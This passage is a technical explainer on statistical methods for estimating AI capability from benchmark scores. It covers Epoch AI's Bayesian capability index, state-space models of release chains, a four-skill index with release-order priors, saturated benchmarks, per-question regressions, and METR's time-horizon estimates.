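The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single scale of AI capability that Epoch AI calculates from scores on dozens of benchmarks. It allows for differences in difficulty between benchmarks, as Martin and Quinn's scores do for court cases, but it has no state equation. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so nothing in it pulls the estimate for a release toward the estimate for its predecessor. The index therefore shows how much of a release chain's history the scores can establish without a model of time. Its measurement errors also suggest a value for V in a model that includes time.

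### From the 2025 paper to the current index

The index uses the method that Ho and colleagues published in 2025. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of the possible scores were missing. They excluded models with scores on fewer than four benchmarks because the method links benchmarks through models that have scores on several of them.

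Ho and colleagues fitted the item response curve by least squares, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated capability was 1.81 and GPT-5's was 2.65.

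The curve predicted scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It did less well for the newest benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks because few models had yet scored well on them. The method takes one average score from each benchmark, so splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight.

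The error bars were a weaker part of the paper because they showed how far an estimate could move before the fit became 5% worse, which doesn't translate into a probability. Epoch AI later used the bootstrap, which refits the model to many resampled versions of the data, and then switched to a Bayesian model in November 2026. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two reasons for the change: better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

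### The Bayesian model in full

Before fitting the model, Epoch AI adjusts the scores for guessing and for faulty questions. On a test with four options per question, random guessing earns 25%, so a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/75, or 60%. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in the first version of FrontierMath's three easier tiers contained errors. The highest possible score was therefore 57%, so a score of 40% becomes 40/57, or 70%.

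Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the rest of the model. The expected score, μ, follows the same S-shaped curve as before, with a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Actual scores scatter around μ with this standard deviation:

standard deviation = 2σ√(μ(1 − μ))

Each benchmark has its own noise parameter σ, which is the standard deviation of its scores when the expected score is 50%. With σ = 0.1, scores scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50%, but by only 4.4 points around 95%. The scatter shrinks near the ends of the scale because scores can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%.

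A normal distribution would allow impossible scores, so Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which covers only the range between 0 and 1:

score ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), where κ = (1 − 4σ²)/(4σ²)

A larger κ means less noise. With σ = 0.1, κ is 24. The beta distribution excludes 0 and 1, so Epoch AI clips scores to the range 0.001 to 0.999.

The priors are listed below. A quantity has a log-normal distribution if its logarithm is normally distributed, and its spread here is the standard deviation of that logarithm.

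| Unknown | Prior | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of each model | Uniform from −50 to 50 | – |
| Difficulty of each benchmark | Uniform from −50 to 50 | Difficulties sum to 0 |
| Slope of each benchmark | Log-normal, median 1, spread learned from the data | Slopes multiply to 1 |
| Noise σ of each benchmark | Log-normal, median and spread learned from the data | Between 0 and 0.5 |
| Median noise across benchmarks | Log-normal, median 0.1, spread 0.5 | – |
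| Spread of the slopes, and spread of the noise | Log-normal, median 0.5, spread 0.5 for each | – |

If a benchmark has few scores, the priors pull its estimated slope and noise towards those of the other benchmarks. The prior on a model's capability is uniform over a range, so the estimate for a model with few scores isn't pulled towards those of other models.

The index includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%. It then uses all of that model's scores, including those outside this range. An earlier rule required four scores of any size, which would have admitted a model with four scores of 99%.

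These priors apply to a raw scale. Epoch AI then converts each posterior draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

index = 130 + 20 × (capability − capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (capability of GPT-5 − capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Ho and colleagues' raw estimate for GPT-4.5 was 2.09, a third of the way from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, so its index value would be 136.7. These two anchors have no uncertainty on the index because the formula gives them the same values in every draw. Any uncertainty about the raw gap between them appears in the other models' index values instead. If that gap is uncertain by 5%, a model at 174, 44 points above the lower anchor, is uncertain by about 2 points from this source alone.

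FFBS would not work here, since the releases have no order in the model and the noise isn't normal. Epoch AI instead uses the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), which changes all the unknowns together. It follows the gradient of the posterior to find plausible new values and ends each move when the path starts to double back. Capability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated, and with default settings the sampler needs about 12,000 draws in each of four parallel runs. Epoch AI first estimates the correlations in a short pilot run, and then 1,000 draws per run are usually enough.

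### The leading scores

The table gives the five highest scores in the data that Epoch AI used for a trend analysis on 1 September 2026, with 90% intervals from the older bootstrap method.

| Release | Month | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
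| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 158.9 | 156.4 to 161.4 |

The top four are within 1.4 points of one another, while each of their intervals is about six points wide, so their order means little.

Newer releases have since overtaken all five. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 and GPT-6 Astra at 169 in November. They also compute the probability that one model is more capable than another as the share of posterior draws in which its capability is higher. GPT-6 Astra has a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Each draw includes a capability for every model, so these comparisons account for errors that two models share, as whole trajectories did in the comparison of releases 2 and 3.

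A model's index value can change after its release even though the model does not. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable 5.1 had risen to 166 by 23 October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), and Astra had risen to 169 by 11 November. Epoch AI says it fits all the data jointly, so new results for other models can shift a score. New results for the model itself can also shift it. The move to the Bayesian version changed scores too, but by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, according to Bogaart and colleagues.

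These revisions are as large as many gains between releases. Scores used to measure progress along a release chain should therefore all come from the same edition of the index. Comparing launch-day scores would mix changes in capability with revisions to the scale.

### The case for leaving time out

A model without a state equation can estimate that a release was worse than its predecessor. In Epoch AI's September data, xAI's Grok 4.20, from February 2026, has an index of 152.1 (interval 149.3 to 154.1), and Grok 4.3 Beta, from April, has 149.2 (interval 147.8 to 150.6). If the errors are independent and roughly normal, there is about a 96% chance that capability fell.

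A state equation could remove that finding. Suppose an analyst treats the two index values as measurements, with variances of 2.1 and 0.7 taken from the intervals, and ignores xAI's other releases. The analyst assumes a W of 2 and a drift of 2.3 points, which is the recent pace of the leading models over two months. Smoothing then lowers the estimate for Grok 4.20 to 149.8 and raises the one for Grok 4.3 Beta to 149.9, so a fall of 2.9 points becomes a rise of 0.1. With a W of 8, a fall of 1.6 points remains. The forecast error under the smaller W is 2.4 standard deviations, so a careful analyst would notice a problem, but a reader who saw only the smoothed estimates would not.

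A filter can also smooth away a real jump in capability. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the leading scores up to September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the following year's models. During that year, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A filter with a small W would have pulled its estimates for the first of these models down towards the old trend.

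Leaving time out of the index also means that its capability estimates can be used to test for a trend without already assuming one. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities first, then fits a trend line to the 13 reasoning models that held the record when they came out. The line rises by 14 points a year. For the week of Claude Fable 5.2's release, it predicted a new record of about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. The actual score was 174, at the top of that range. If steady growth had been built into the index, its estimate for Fable 5.2 would have been lower and closer to the prediction.

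However, fitting the line to record-holders introduces its own bias. A release counts as a record if its estimate exceeds every earlier one, so releases whose errors happen to be positive are more likely to qualify. GPT-5 Pro qualified by 0.3 points, with an interval more than three points wide. With trajectories drawn from a state-space model, the analyst could identify the record-holders separately in each draw and so account for the uncertainty about which releases set records.

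### What a thinly tested release loses

Leaving time out hurts the estimates most for releases with few informative scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, has an index of 143.8 and an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The top of that interval is higher than the 156.4 that Qwen 3.8 Max scored almost a year later, after the leading models had gained more than ten points.

Alibaba's neighbouring releases suggest a narrower range. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, from July 2025, is at 144.8, and Qwen 3.5 Plus, from February 2026, is at 147.2. If capability follows a random walk with no drift and a variance of 1 per month, the same rate as the smaller W in the Grok example, these two releases alone imply an estimate of 145.8 for Qwen3-Max, with a 90% interval from 143.2 to 148.4. That interval is less than a third as wide as Epoch AI's, even though the calculation uses none of Qwen3-Max's own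 scores.

The narrow interval is an improvement only if the three releases belong to one gradual line of development. If Qwen3-Max was a much larger system than the July release, its capability could have jumped, and the narrow interval could be wrong. The wide interval doesn't assume gradual development, but it is of little use to someone who needs to know whether Qwen3-Max was close to the best models of its time.

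Epoch AI's statistical model shares some information between releases. A predecessor's scores help determine a benchmark's estimated difficulty, which affects the successor's capability estimate. But scores from any other developer's model help in the same way, so the predecessor has no special role.

### A benchmark as a measuring instrument

A benchmark can measure capability only over a limited range, because the item response curve flattens at both ends. The steeper the slope, the narrower that range. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs about 13 more index points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar capability better,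 while WeirdML remains useful over a wider range.

We can turn this into an error in index points by dividing the noise in the score by the steepness of the curve. The curve's steepness at an expected score μ is slope × μ(1 − μ), so:

error in capability ≈ 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)) / (slope × μ(1 − μ)) = 2σ / (slope × √(μ(1 − μ)))

With a slope of 0.21 and σ = 0.1, the curve rises by 5.25 percentage points per index point at an expected score of 50%, so noise of 10 percentage points becomes an error of 1.9 index points. At 95%, the noise is only 4.4 percentage points, but the curve rises by just one percentage point per index point, so the error is 4.4 index points.

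The next table extends the calculation to other scores and to the shallower slope, again with σ = 0.1. V is the square of the error.

| Expected score | Error, slope 0.21 | V, slope 0.21 | Error, slope 0.08 | V, slope 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 25 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 39 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 10 | 8.3 | 69 |
| 95% | 4.4 | 19 | 11.5 | 132 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 92 | 25.1 | 631 |

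Comparing the columns row by row slightly favors the steep benchmark, because the same model would not get the same score on both. A model 18 points above their shared difficulty has an expected score of 98% on the steep benchmark and 81% on the shallow one. At that capability level the two are about equally precise, and for stronger models the shallow one is more precise.

### Choosing V for a dynamic linear model

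In the four-release example, the scores were already on the capability scale, and V was 4 for two of the tests and 12 for the third. On the steep benchmark above, a V of 4 corresponds to an expected score of about 65% and a V of 12 to about 92%, so V for a single benchmark would have to grow as the models improved. An analyst who kept V at 4 after scores had passed 90% would trust those scores far too much.

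To use a benchmark score in a DLM, the analyst first converts it to a position on the capability scale:

y = difficulty + ln(score / (1 − score)) / slope

A score of 72% on ARC-AGI becomes a measurement of 149.9, with a V of 4.5 if σ is 0.1. It is better to calculate V from the filter's forecast score than from the actual score. Otherwise a lucky result above 50% gets a larger V, and so less weight, than an unlucky one from the same release.

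The conversion is reliable in the middle of the curve but poor near the ends. For a score of 95%, noise of one standard deviation raises the measurement by 10 index points if it pushes the score up to 99.4%, but lowers it by only 3.2 if it pushes the score down to 90.6%. A normal distribution with a V of 19 is symmetric, so it fits such scores badly.

σ also covers more than random noise. It includes everything that makes a score depart from the curve, such as an unusual test setup or a developer's special strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models tended to beat the curve on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini models beat it on GeoBench, which tests whether models can locate images. A strength of this kind probably recurs in the developer's next release, so a DLM should give it a persistent offset, like a polling firm's house effect, instead of treating it as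 fresh noise.

A model's strengths in particular fields matter more when benchmark coverage changes. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for fields such as mathematics, which keep each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but re-estimate capability from that field alone. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, compared with 166 overall at the time. If evaluators had run only mathematics benchmarks in the first week, Astra would have seemed about four points better than it did with the full set, a gap of two standard deviations when V is 4. An index with several skills can represent the difference directly.

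It is safer to model the benchmark scores themselves, and estimate difficulty along with capability, than to use the published index values as measurements. The index values are easier to use, and their intervals can be converted to a measurement variance V. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval, for example, is 6.4 points wide, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 and a V of about 4. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are fixed at 130 and 150, so their V would be zero, and the filter would force every trajectory through those values as if evaluators had measured both releases perfectly. The index values also share errors, because overestimating a benchmark's difficulty raises the value of every model that took it.

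### Scores of 100%

Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified a weakness in the new model within days of its introduction. The index depends on Epoch AI's choice of 0.999 as the highest usable score.

Under the beta distribution, the capability that best fits a single perfect score would be infinite without clipping. Clipping makes it finite, but its value then depends on the limit. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and σ = 0.1, the best-fitting capability is 17 points above the benchmark's difficulty if the limit is 0.99, 21 points if it is 0.999 and 23 points if it is 0.9999. The data give no reason to choose one limit over another. On a test with 50 questions, for instance, no score between 98% and 100% is possible.

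The effect on a model's index is smaller than it appears from these figures, because the model must also have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which constrain the estimate. But perfect scores also influence the benchmark's estimated slope and noise, which affect the index of every model tested on it. The problem is likely to be worst for the strongest releases, since they have the most perfect scores.

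Ho and colleagues' least-squares fit did not need clipping, because the squared gap between 100% and a prediction of 98% is tiny. A Bayesian model could also avoid clipping by modeling the number of correct answers instead of the percentage, using a beta-binomial distribution. The model would draw a success rate from a beta distribution and then use that rate to draw the number of correct answers, so it could handle a score of 50 out of 50 without adjustment. The analyst would need the number of questions in each benchmark, and the method would not suit benchmarks that award partial credit. Until Epoch AI adopts such a model, it could publish the leading scores under two or three clipping limits.

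### Reading transcripts after a benchmark saturates

A benchmark is saturated once several models score close to 100% and it can no longer distinguish between them. Researchers usually respond by building a harder one, but this takes time, and the new scores can't be compared directly with older models' scores on the old benchmark. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) proposes keeping the old benchmark and examining how each model solved the questions, using transcripts that record all of its reasoning, tool use and messages.

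The study simulated saturation with past results from science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity benchmarks. It grouped models by the half-year they appeared in and counted a question as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. The methods under test received only correct answers to those questions, so the scores gave them no information. For comparison, the study took each model's true capability from an item response model fitted to the remaining, harder questions.

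The best method used a language model to judge pairs of transcripts, one from a new model and one from an older model of known capability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its estimates had a mean squared error of 0.26, while the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores was 5.3 times as large. The typical error fell from about 1.2 units to 0.5 units on the study's capability scale. Methods that scored transcripts one at a time or relied on features such as length did not reliably beat the baseline.

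However, the baseline was easy to beat. It assigned every new model the average capability of models from the previous six months, although new models are usually better than old ones. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore come from recognising general progress, which a state-space model would include through its drift term.

The results also varied over time. In mathematics and science, the judge did not beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025 and solved problems in a way the judges had not seen.

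Another obstacle is access to the models' reasoning. When the researchers removed it from the transcripts, the squared error became three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. Developers of closed models often withhold this reasoning, so the study relied mainly on reasoning models with public weights. The method may work less well for the closed models at the top of Epoch AI's index.

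In a DLM, a transcript estimate could be another measurement with its own observation variance V. The analyst could set V from the judge's errors on earlier models, but that value would be too small for a new kind of system. The state equation is also least reliable for such a release. The forecast and the transcript estimate would probably both be too low, and the filter would combine them into a narrower interval despite their shared error.

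## A four-skill index that links successive releases

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, has built an index that assumes each release in a chain probably improves on the one before. The estimate for a release with few test results can therefore draw on its predecessor, which Epoch AI's index does not allow. This assumption is the closest published counterpart in AI to a state equation. The index also replaces the single capability with four skills, which raises the question of whether a chain moves along one scale.

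General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added human results to Ho and colleagues' one-dimensional scale to give its numbers a meaning outside AI. But science and technology graduates solve 98% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI, while skilled people from outside the field answer only 22% of GPQA Diamond's science questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single ranking of the benchmarks by difficulty fits both people and these models. The lab therefore moved to four skills in September 2026.

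### Four skills from about six scores

Each test-taker, whether an AI model or a group of people, has four skills, θ₁ to θ₄. The expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − b)))

Here g is the score from guessing, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and the positive loadings a₁ to a₄ set how much each skill counts. Actual scores vary around this value with beta noise, as in Epoch AI's model.

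A strong skill can make up for a weak one. Suppose a benchmark has no guessing, a difficulty of 2, and loadings of 1.5 on the first skill, 0.5 on the second and almost zero on the other two. A release with 1 on both of the first two skills has an expected score of 50%, and so does a release with 0.5 on the first and 2.5 on the second. Telling the two releases apart requires benchmarks with different loadings.

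The lab named each skill based on the benchmarks that depend on it most. These are abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI for Fluid Intelligence, tests such as GPQA and FrontierMath for Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning, long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro for Agentic Capabilities, and older question-answering tests for Legacy QA.

Only 6% of the cells in the lab's table contain a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four skills. This is partly because the lab enters each level of thinking effort as a separate test-taker, but public records are sparse in any case. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered 4,493 scores for 188 models and 316 benchmarks, which filled 7.6% of their table. They then dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8, which left 84 models, 133 benchmarks and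 a table 23.3% full. Requiring 16 scores per benchmark instead of 8 would raise that to 47.6% but leave only 53 models. Filtering this way makes the table denser by discarding rarely tested releases, which leaves gaps in the release chains.

The nine human groups range from average people to committees of experts, but the same group name can cover different kinds of people on different tests. On GPQA, the "Domain Expert" is a scientist with a doctorate, while on a set of hard mathematics problems it is a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

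### What the ordering priors added

With so few scores, many combinations of skills and loadings fit equally well, and repeated runs of the sampler produced different sets of axes. The lab added two priors to narrow the choice. The first imposes a strict ordering on the human groups, in which an expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every skill, and a committee is at least as good as its members. The second favours improvement from one release to the next in chains such as the GPT flagships and the Claude Opus line. The expected improvement grows with the time between releases, but the scores can override this prior.

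The lab compared versions of the model by leave-one-out prediction. This method measures how probable each score is under a model fitted to all the other scores, and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. The last column gives each version's total relative to that of the final version, with standard errors.

| Version | Sets of axes found | Predictive score |
|---|---|---|
| One skill | 1 | −1,000 ± 33 |
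| Four skills, neither prior | 2 | −107 ± 18 |
| Four skills, human ordering only | 2 | −109 ± 17 |
| Three skills, both priors | 2 | −191 ± 14 |
| Four skills, both priors | 1 | 0 |

The human ordering alone did not improve prediction. Prediction improved when the lab added the release prior, and the gain is about six times its standard error. This is good evidence that the order of releases carries information that a sparse set of scores lacks.

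The test is weaker evidence about forecasting, because when the lab leaves out one score, the model usually still has the release's other scores and those of later releases. That makes the test resemble smoothing more than filtering. Some of the improvement may also have come from settling on one set of axes. The gap of 1,000 between one skill and four is harder to interpret. The comparison includes the human groups, whose results no single skill could fit, so the gap does not show that AI releases alone need four skills.

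In the final version, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and 18 older or small models differently on the agentic axis from the other six. Both solutions fit the scores equally well. The best models have probably passed the average person on Fluid Intelligence in the six majority runs, but not in the other four. We can't read this split as a 60% probability that they have, because the solution a run reaches depends partly on where it starts. The statistical model's predictive intervals were also wider than the data required.

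No model released after mid-2024 has scores on the eight benchmarks that most purely define the Legacy QA skill. The positions of newer releases on this axis therefore come from the prior, and the lab leaves the axis out of its forecasts.

### The release prior as a state equation

The table sets the lab's model beside the dynamic linear model from the four-release example.

| Dynamic linear model | Four-skill index |
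|---|---|
| State of the previous release, θₜ₋₁ | Four skills of the previous release in the chain |
| Drift, d | Expected gain, larger after a longer gap |
| Random change with variance W | Room for the scores to show a smaller gain or a fall |
| Scores linear in the state, with normal errors | S-shaped curve with beta noise |
| One state for each release | A separate set of skills for each level of thinking effort, tied to the base release |

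The first two rows match closely. Because the expected gain is tied to time, a developer gets no extra credit for shipping many small updates instead of one large one. For the uncertainty to work the same way, W must also grow in proportion to time. If every step had a standard deviation of 1 regardless of the gap, twelve monthly updates would give a standard deviation of 3.5 for the year, while a single annual release would give 1.

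With four skills, W contains four variances and six covariances. These ten numbers and the four drifts all have to be estimated from a chain of only a few steps.

The covariances let a score on one skill change the estimate of another. Suppose the forecasts for a release's mathematics and agentic skills each have a variance of 5, with a covariance of 4. The release takes only a mathematics test with V = 5 and scores 5 points above its forecast. The filter divides each skill's covariance with mathematics by the total variance of the score, which is 5 + 5 = 10. It then raises the mathematics estimate by 5/10 of the 5-point difference, or 2.5 points, and the agentic estimate by 4/10, or 2 points. With a covariance of zero, the agentic estimate would not change. If the analyst estimated the covariance from releases that improved at everything, the filter would raise the agentic estimate too much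 for a release whose developer had concentrated on mathematics.

### What an FFBS step would change

The lab fitted its model with PyMC, a software package whose standard sampler is NUTS, the method Epoch AI uses. Each draw contains the skills of every release, so it includes a whole trajectory for every chain. In its forecasts, the lab uses these trajectories to work out, separately for each draw, which releases set records.

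FFBS could replace the current step for drawing the skills. Once the analyst had converted the percentage scores into roughly normal measurements, FFBS would draw each chain's path in one pass, given the loadings, difficulties, drifts and variances. The posterior would stay the same if the priors and the treatment of noise did. FFBS would not fill any empty cells or show whether the majority or the minority runs were right.

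FFBS might even make a second solution harder to find. In a Gibbs sampler, it would draw the skills with the loadings fixed, and another step would draw the loadings with the skills fixed, but both have to change together to get from one solution to the other.

However, the forward pass would be useful in its own right because its forecast errors are a more direct test of the release prior than leave-one-out prediction.

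### Several skills that rise together

Other studies differ on how many dimensions benchmark scores have. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor explaining 75% of the variance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on shared benchmarks and best predicted hidden scores. Their method recovers hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points, without linking successive releases.

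Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds a first component that captures about half the variance and a second on the border of statistical significance. The second component is higher for models that do well on agentic tasks but poorly on vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar models before the analysis, so the component's exact size is uncertain, but the pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

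The dominance of the first component is weaker evidence about successive releases than it seems. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.90 between single benchmarks and its index, but Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that sparse data over long periods inflate such correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

This effect can be strong, as an invented example shows. Two skills both rise by 15 points a year, and each release departs from the trend independently on each skill, with a standard deviation of 3 points on each. The correlation between the skills is 0.95 across releases spread evenly over three years, but 0.12 among releases from the same three months. An analyst could find a near-perfect general factor in the three-year record even though a release that beat the trend on one skill was no more likely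 to beat it on the other. Departures from the trend make up a large part of the change between two neighbouring releases.

Epoch AI describes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives every score, while in a "contingent" world, developers improve many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Epoch AI treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. A single state with a steady drift would suit the deep world, but in the contingent world it would work only as long as developers kept dividing their effort among abilities in the same way.

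The lab's runs differ on what the axes are, which would not happen if researchers fixed the axes in advance. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* does this with ADeLe, which rates the demands of each question, so adding a new model does not shift the scale. The paper finds almost entirely linear trends. However, it leaves out Claude and tests only text, and none of its questions rates above level 5, which weakens the estimates for the strongest models.

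### Questions that newer releases get wrong

A new release can raise average accuracy while doing worse on many individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two pairs of small models each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, average accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, with accuracy rising on 11.0% of the questions and falling on 10.3%. (Cacioli also gives higher Llama counts, equivalent to 16% and 14%.) From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%, with accuracy rising on 15.3% of the questions and falling on 12.7%.

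Cacioli notes that 254 Qwen questions got worse, which is within the range expected from randomly swapping the version labels (up to 299). But giving each of the 560 changed questions a random direction would produce the same upper limit. The test therefore seems to show whether gains outnumber losses, and provides little evidence about whether the changes are real. The size of the changes is better evidence, because scores on at least half of the 560 questions moved by 90 percentage points or more. If a model's success rate on a question had not changed, two sets of ten answers would differ by that much at most once in about 25,000 questions.

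Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found the same mixture in much stronger models. They ran 900 questions 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and counted a question as changed if its success rate moved by at least 20 points and the difference was statistically significant.

| Step | Benchmark | Change in average (points) | Questions improved | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
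| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA (knowledge) | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench (instructions) | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu chose these benchmarks because the models still had room to change on them, so the shares would be lower on easier tests.

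A statistical model with a single ability cannot reproduce these results question by question, because a rise in ability raises the expected score on every question. Xu and Wu make this point about an anonymous study, then under review, that fits a dynamic item response model to 18 GPT models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. The study tracks one ability over time, much as Martin and Quinn track a justice's position. Xu and Wu do not say whether it used FFBS.

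A model of average scores can still tolerate much of this movement. If questions change independently, the gains and losses partly cancel, and the remainder acts like measurement error. In the Qwen comparison, 28% of the questions moved by an average of 77 points. Independent changes on that scale would add an error of about 0.9 points to the average of 2,000 questions, and about 4 points to the average of 100. The analyst can allow for this error with a larger V.

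Increasing V is the wrong fix when scores across a whole subject move together. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, economics and psychology, whereas Qwen 3 got worse at law and better at the other three. The fall in mathematics from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is less clear. Of the 24 questions whose results changed, 15 got worse, and if each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, at least 15 would get worse about 15% of the time. The fall on IFBench is too lopsided to be chance, but it shrinks from 3.9 points to 0.04 when Xu and Wu ignore small departures from the required format. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol was worse at following instructions therefore depends on whether exact formatting counts as part of that skill.

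Given these comparisons, it is unsafe to assume that models improve on every skill from one release to the next. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, add a small example from outside the usual benchmarks. They asked three successive Llama models of the same size to answer questionnaires in the role of real people. The newest got the direction right for 10 of 14 relationships between questionnaires, while each of the older two got 13 right. With only 14 relationships, the difference could be due to chance.

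### One changing system or a series of products

Successive releases may share little more than a developer and a name. An update such as Llama 3.1 might count as a later state of the same system, but a newly trained model is a separate system.

The developer's data, methods, staff and computing power are probably what carries over from one release to the next. The Claude models' shared profile supports this, since it persisted through several generations. Cai and colleagues' model also assigns its latent skills to the model family rather than to the single release. Kearns found that the dominant factor in leaderboard results is often a proxy for model size. If so, the developer chooses part of the state for each release, and a small, cheap model would appear as a collapse in capability. The lab avoids this by following flagships, but that selection itself makes improvement more likely, because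 a developer has little reason to give the flagship name to a weaker model.

We can write the two interpretations as different models. In the first, capability itself follows the state equation, as in the four-release example. In the second, the state η is what the developer is able to build, and each release departs from it by an amount u that does not carry over:

ηₜ = ηₜ₋₁ + d + wₜ, with wₜ drawn from N(0, W)

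θₜ = ηₜ + uₜ, with uₜ drawn from N(0, U)

Suppose the estimate for the previous state has a variance of 1, and a new release scores 6 points below its forecast on a test with V = 1. Under the first model, with W = 4, the forecast variance is 5 and the gain is 5/6. The estimate for the release drops by 5 points, and so does the forecast for its successor. Under the second model, with W = 1 and U = 3, the estimate for the release also drops by 5 points. But the developer's state has a forecast variance of only 2, so its gain is 2/6, and the forecast for the successor drops by 2 points.

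The two models agree on the tested release but differ on the next one, so an analyst cannot choose between them using one release's scores. The analyst would have to see whether chains tend to return to their old path after a surprising release or continue from the new level. A tendency to return would favour the second model, in which a disappointing release is only weak evidence of what its developer can build next.

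## METR's estimates of the rate of progress

With several releases in a chain, an analyst can estimate how fast capability is growing and whether the pace has changed. The best-known estimates come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR measures capability in hours of human work instead of index points, and it uses release dates only after estimating each release's capability separately.

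### Capability in hours of human work

METR's main task suite has about 230 software tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to 30 hours. METR times software engineers on the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid times, so METR uses an expert's estimate for them. A release's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

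METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), a research note by Alexander Barry, describes the first stage of the estimate. Each release attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−steepness × (ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task and h is the release's horizon. This is the item response curve again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. If a release has a horizon of 8 hours and a steepness of 0.7, it has an 81% chance of completing a one-hour task. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is 66 minutes.

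METR fits each curve independently, so one release's results don't affect another's horizon. It then fits a straight line to the log horizons against release date, and the slope gives the doubling time. In state-space terms, the line is a constant drift with a process variance W of zero, and every departure from it counts as error.

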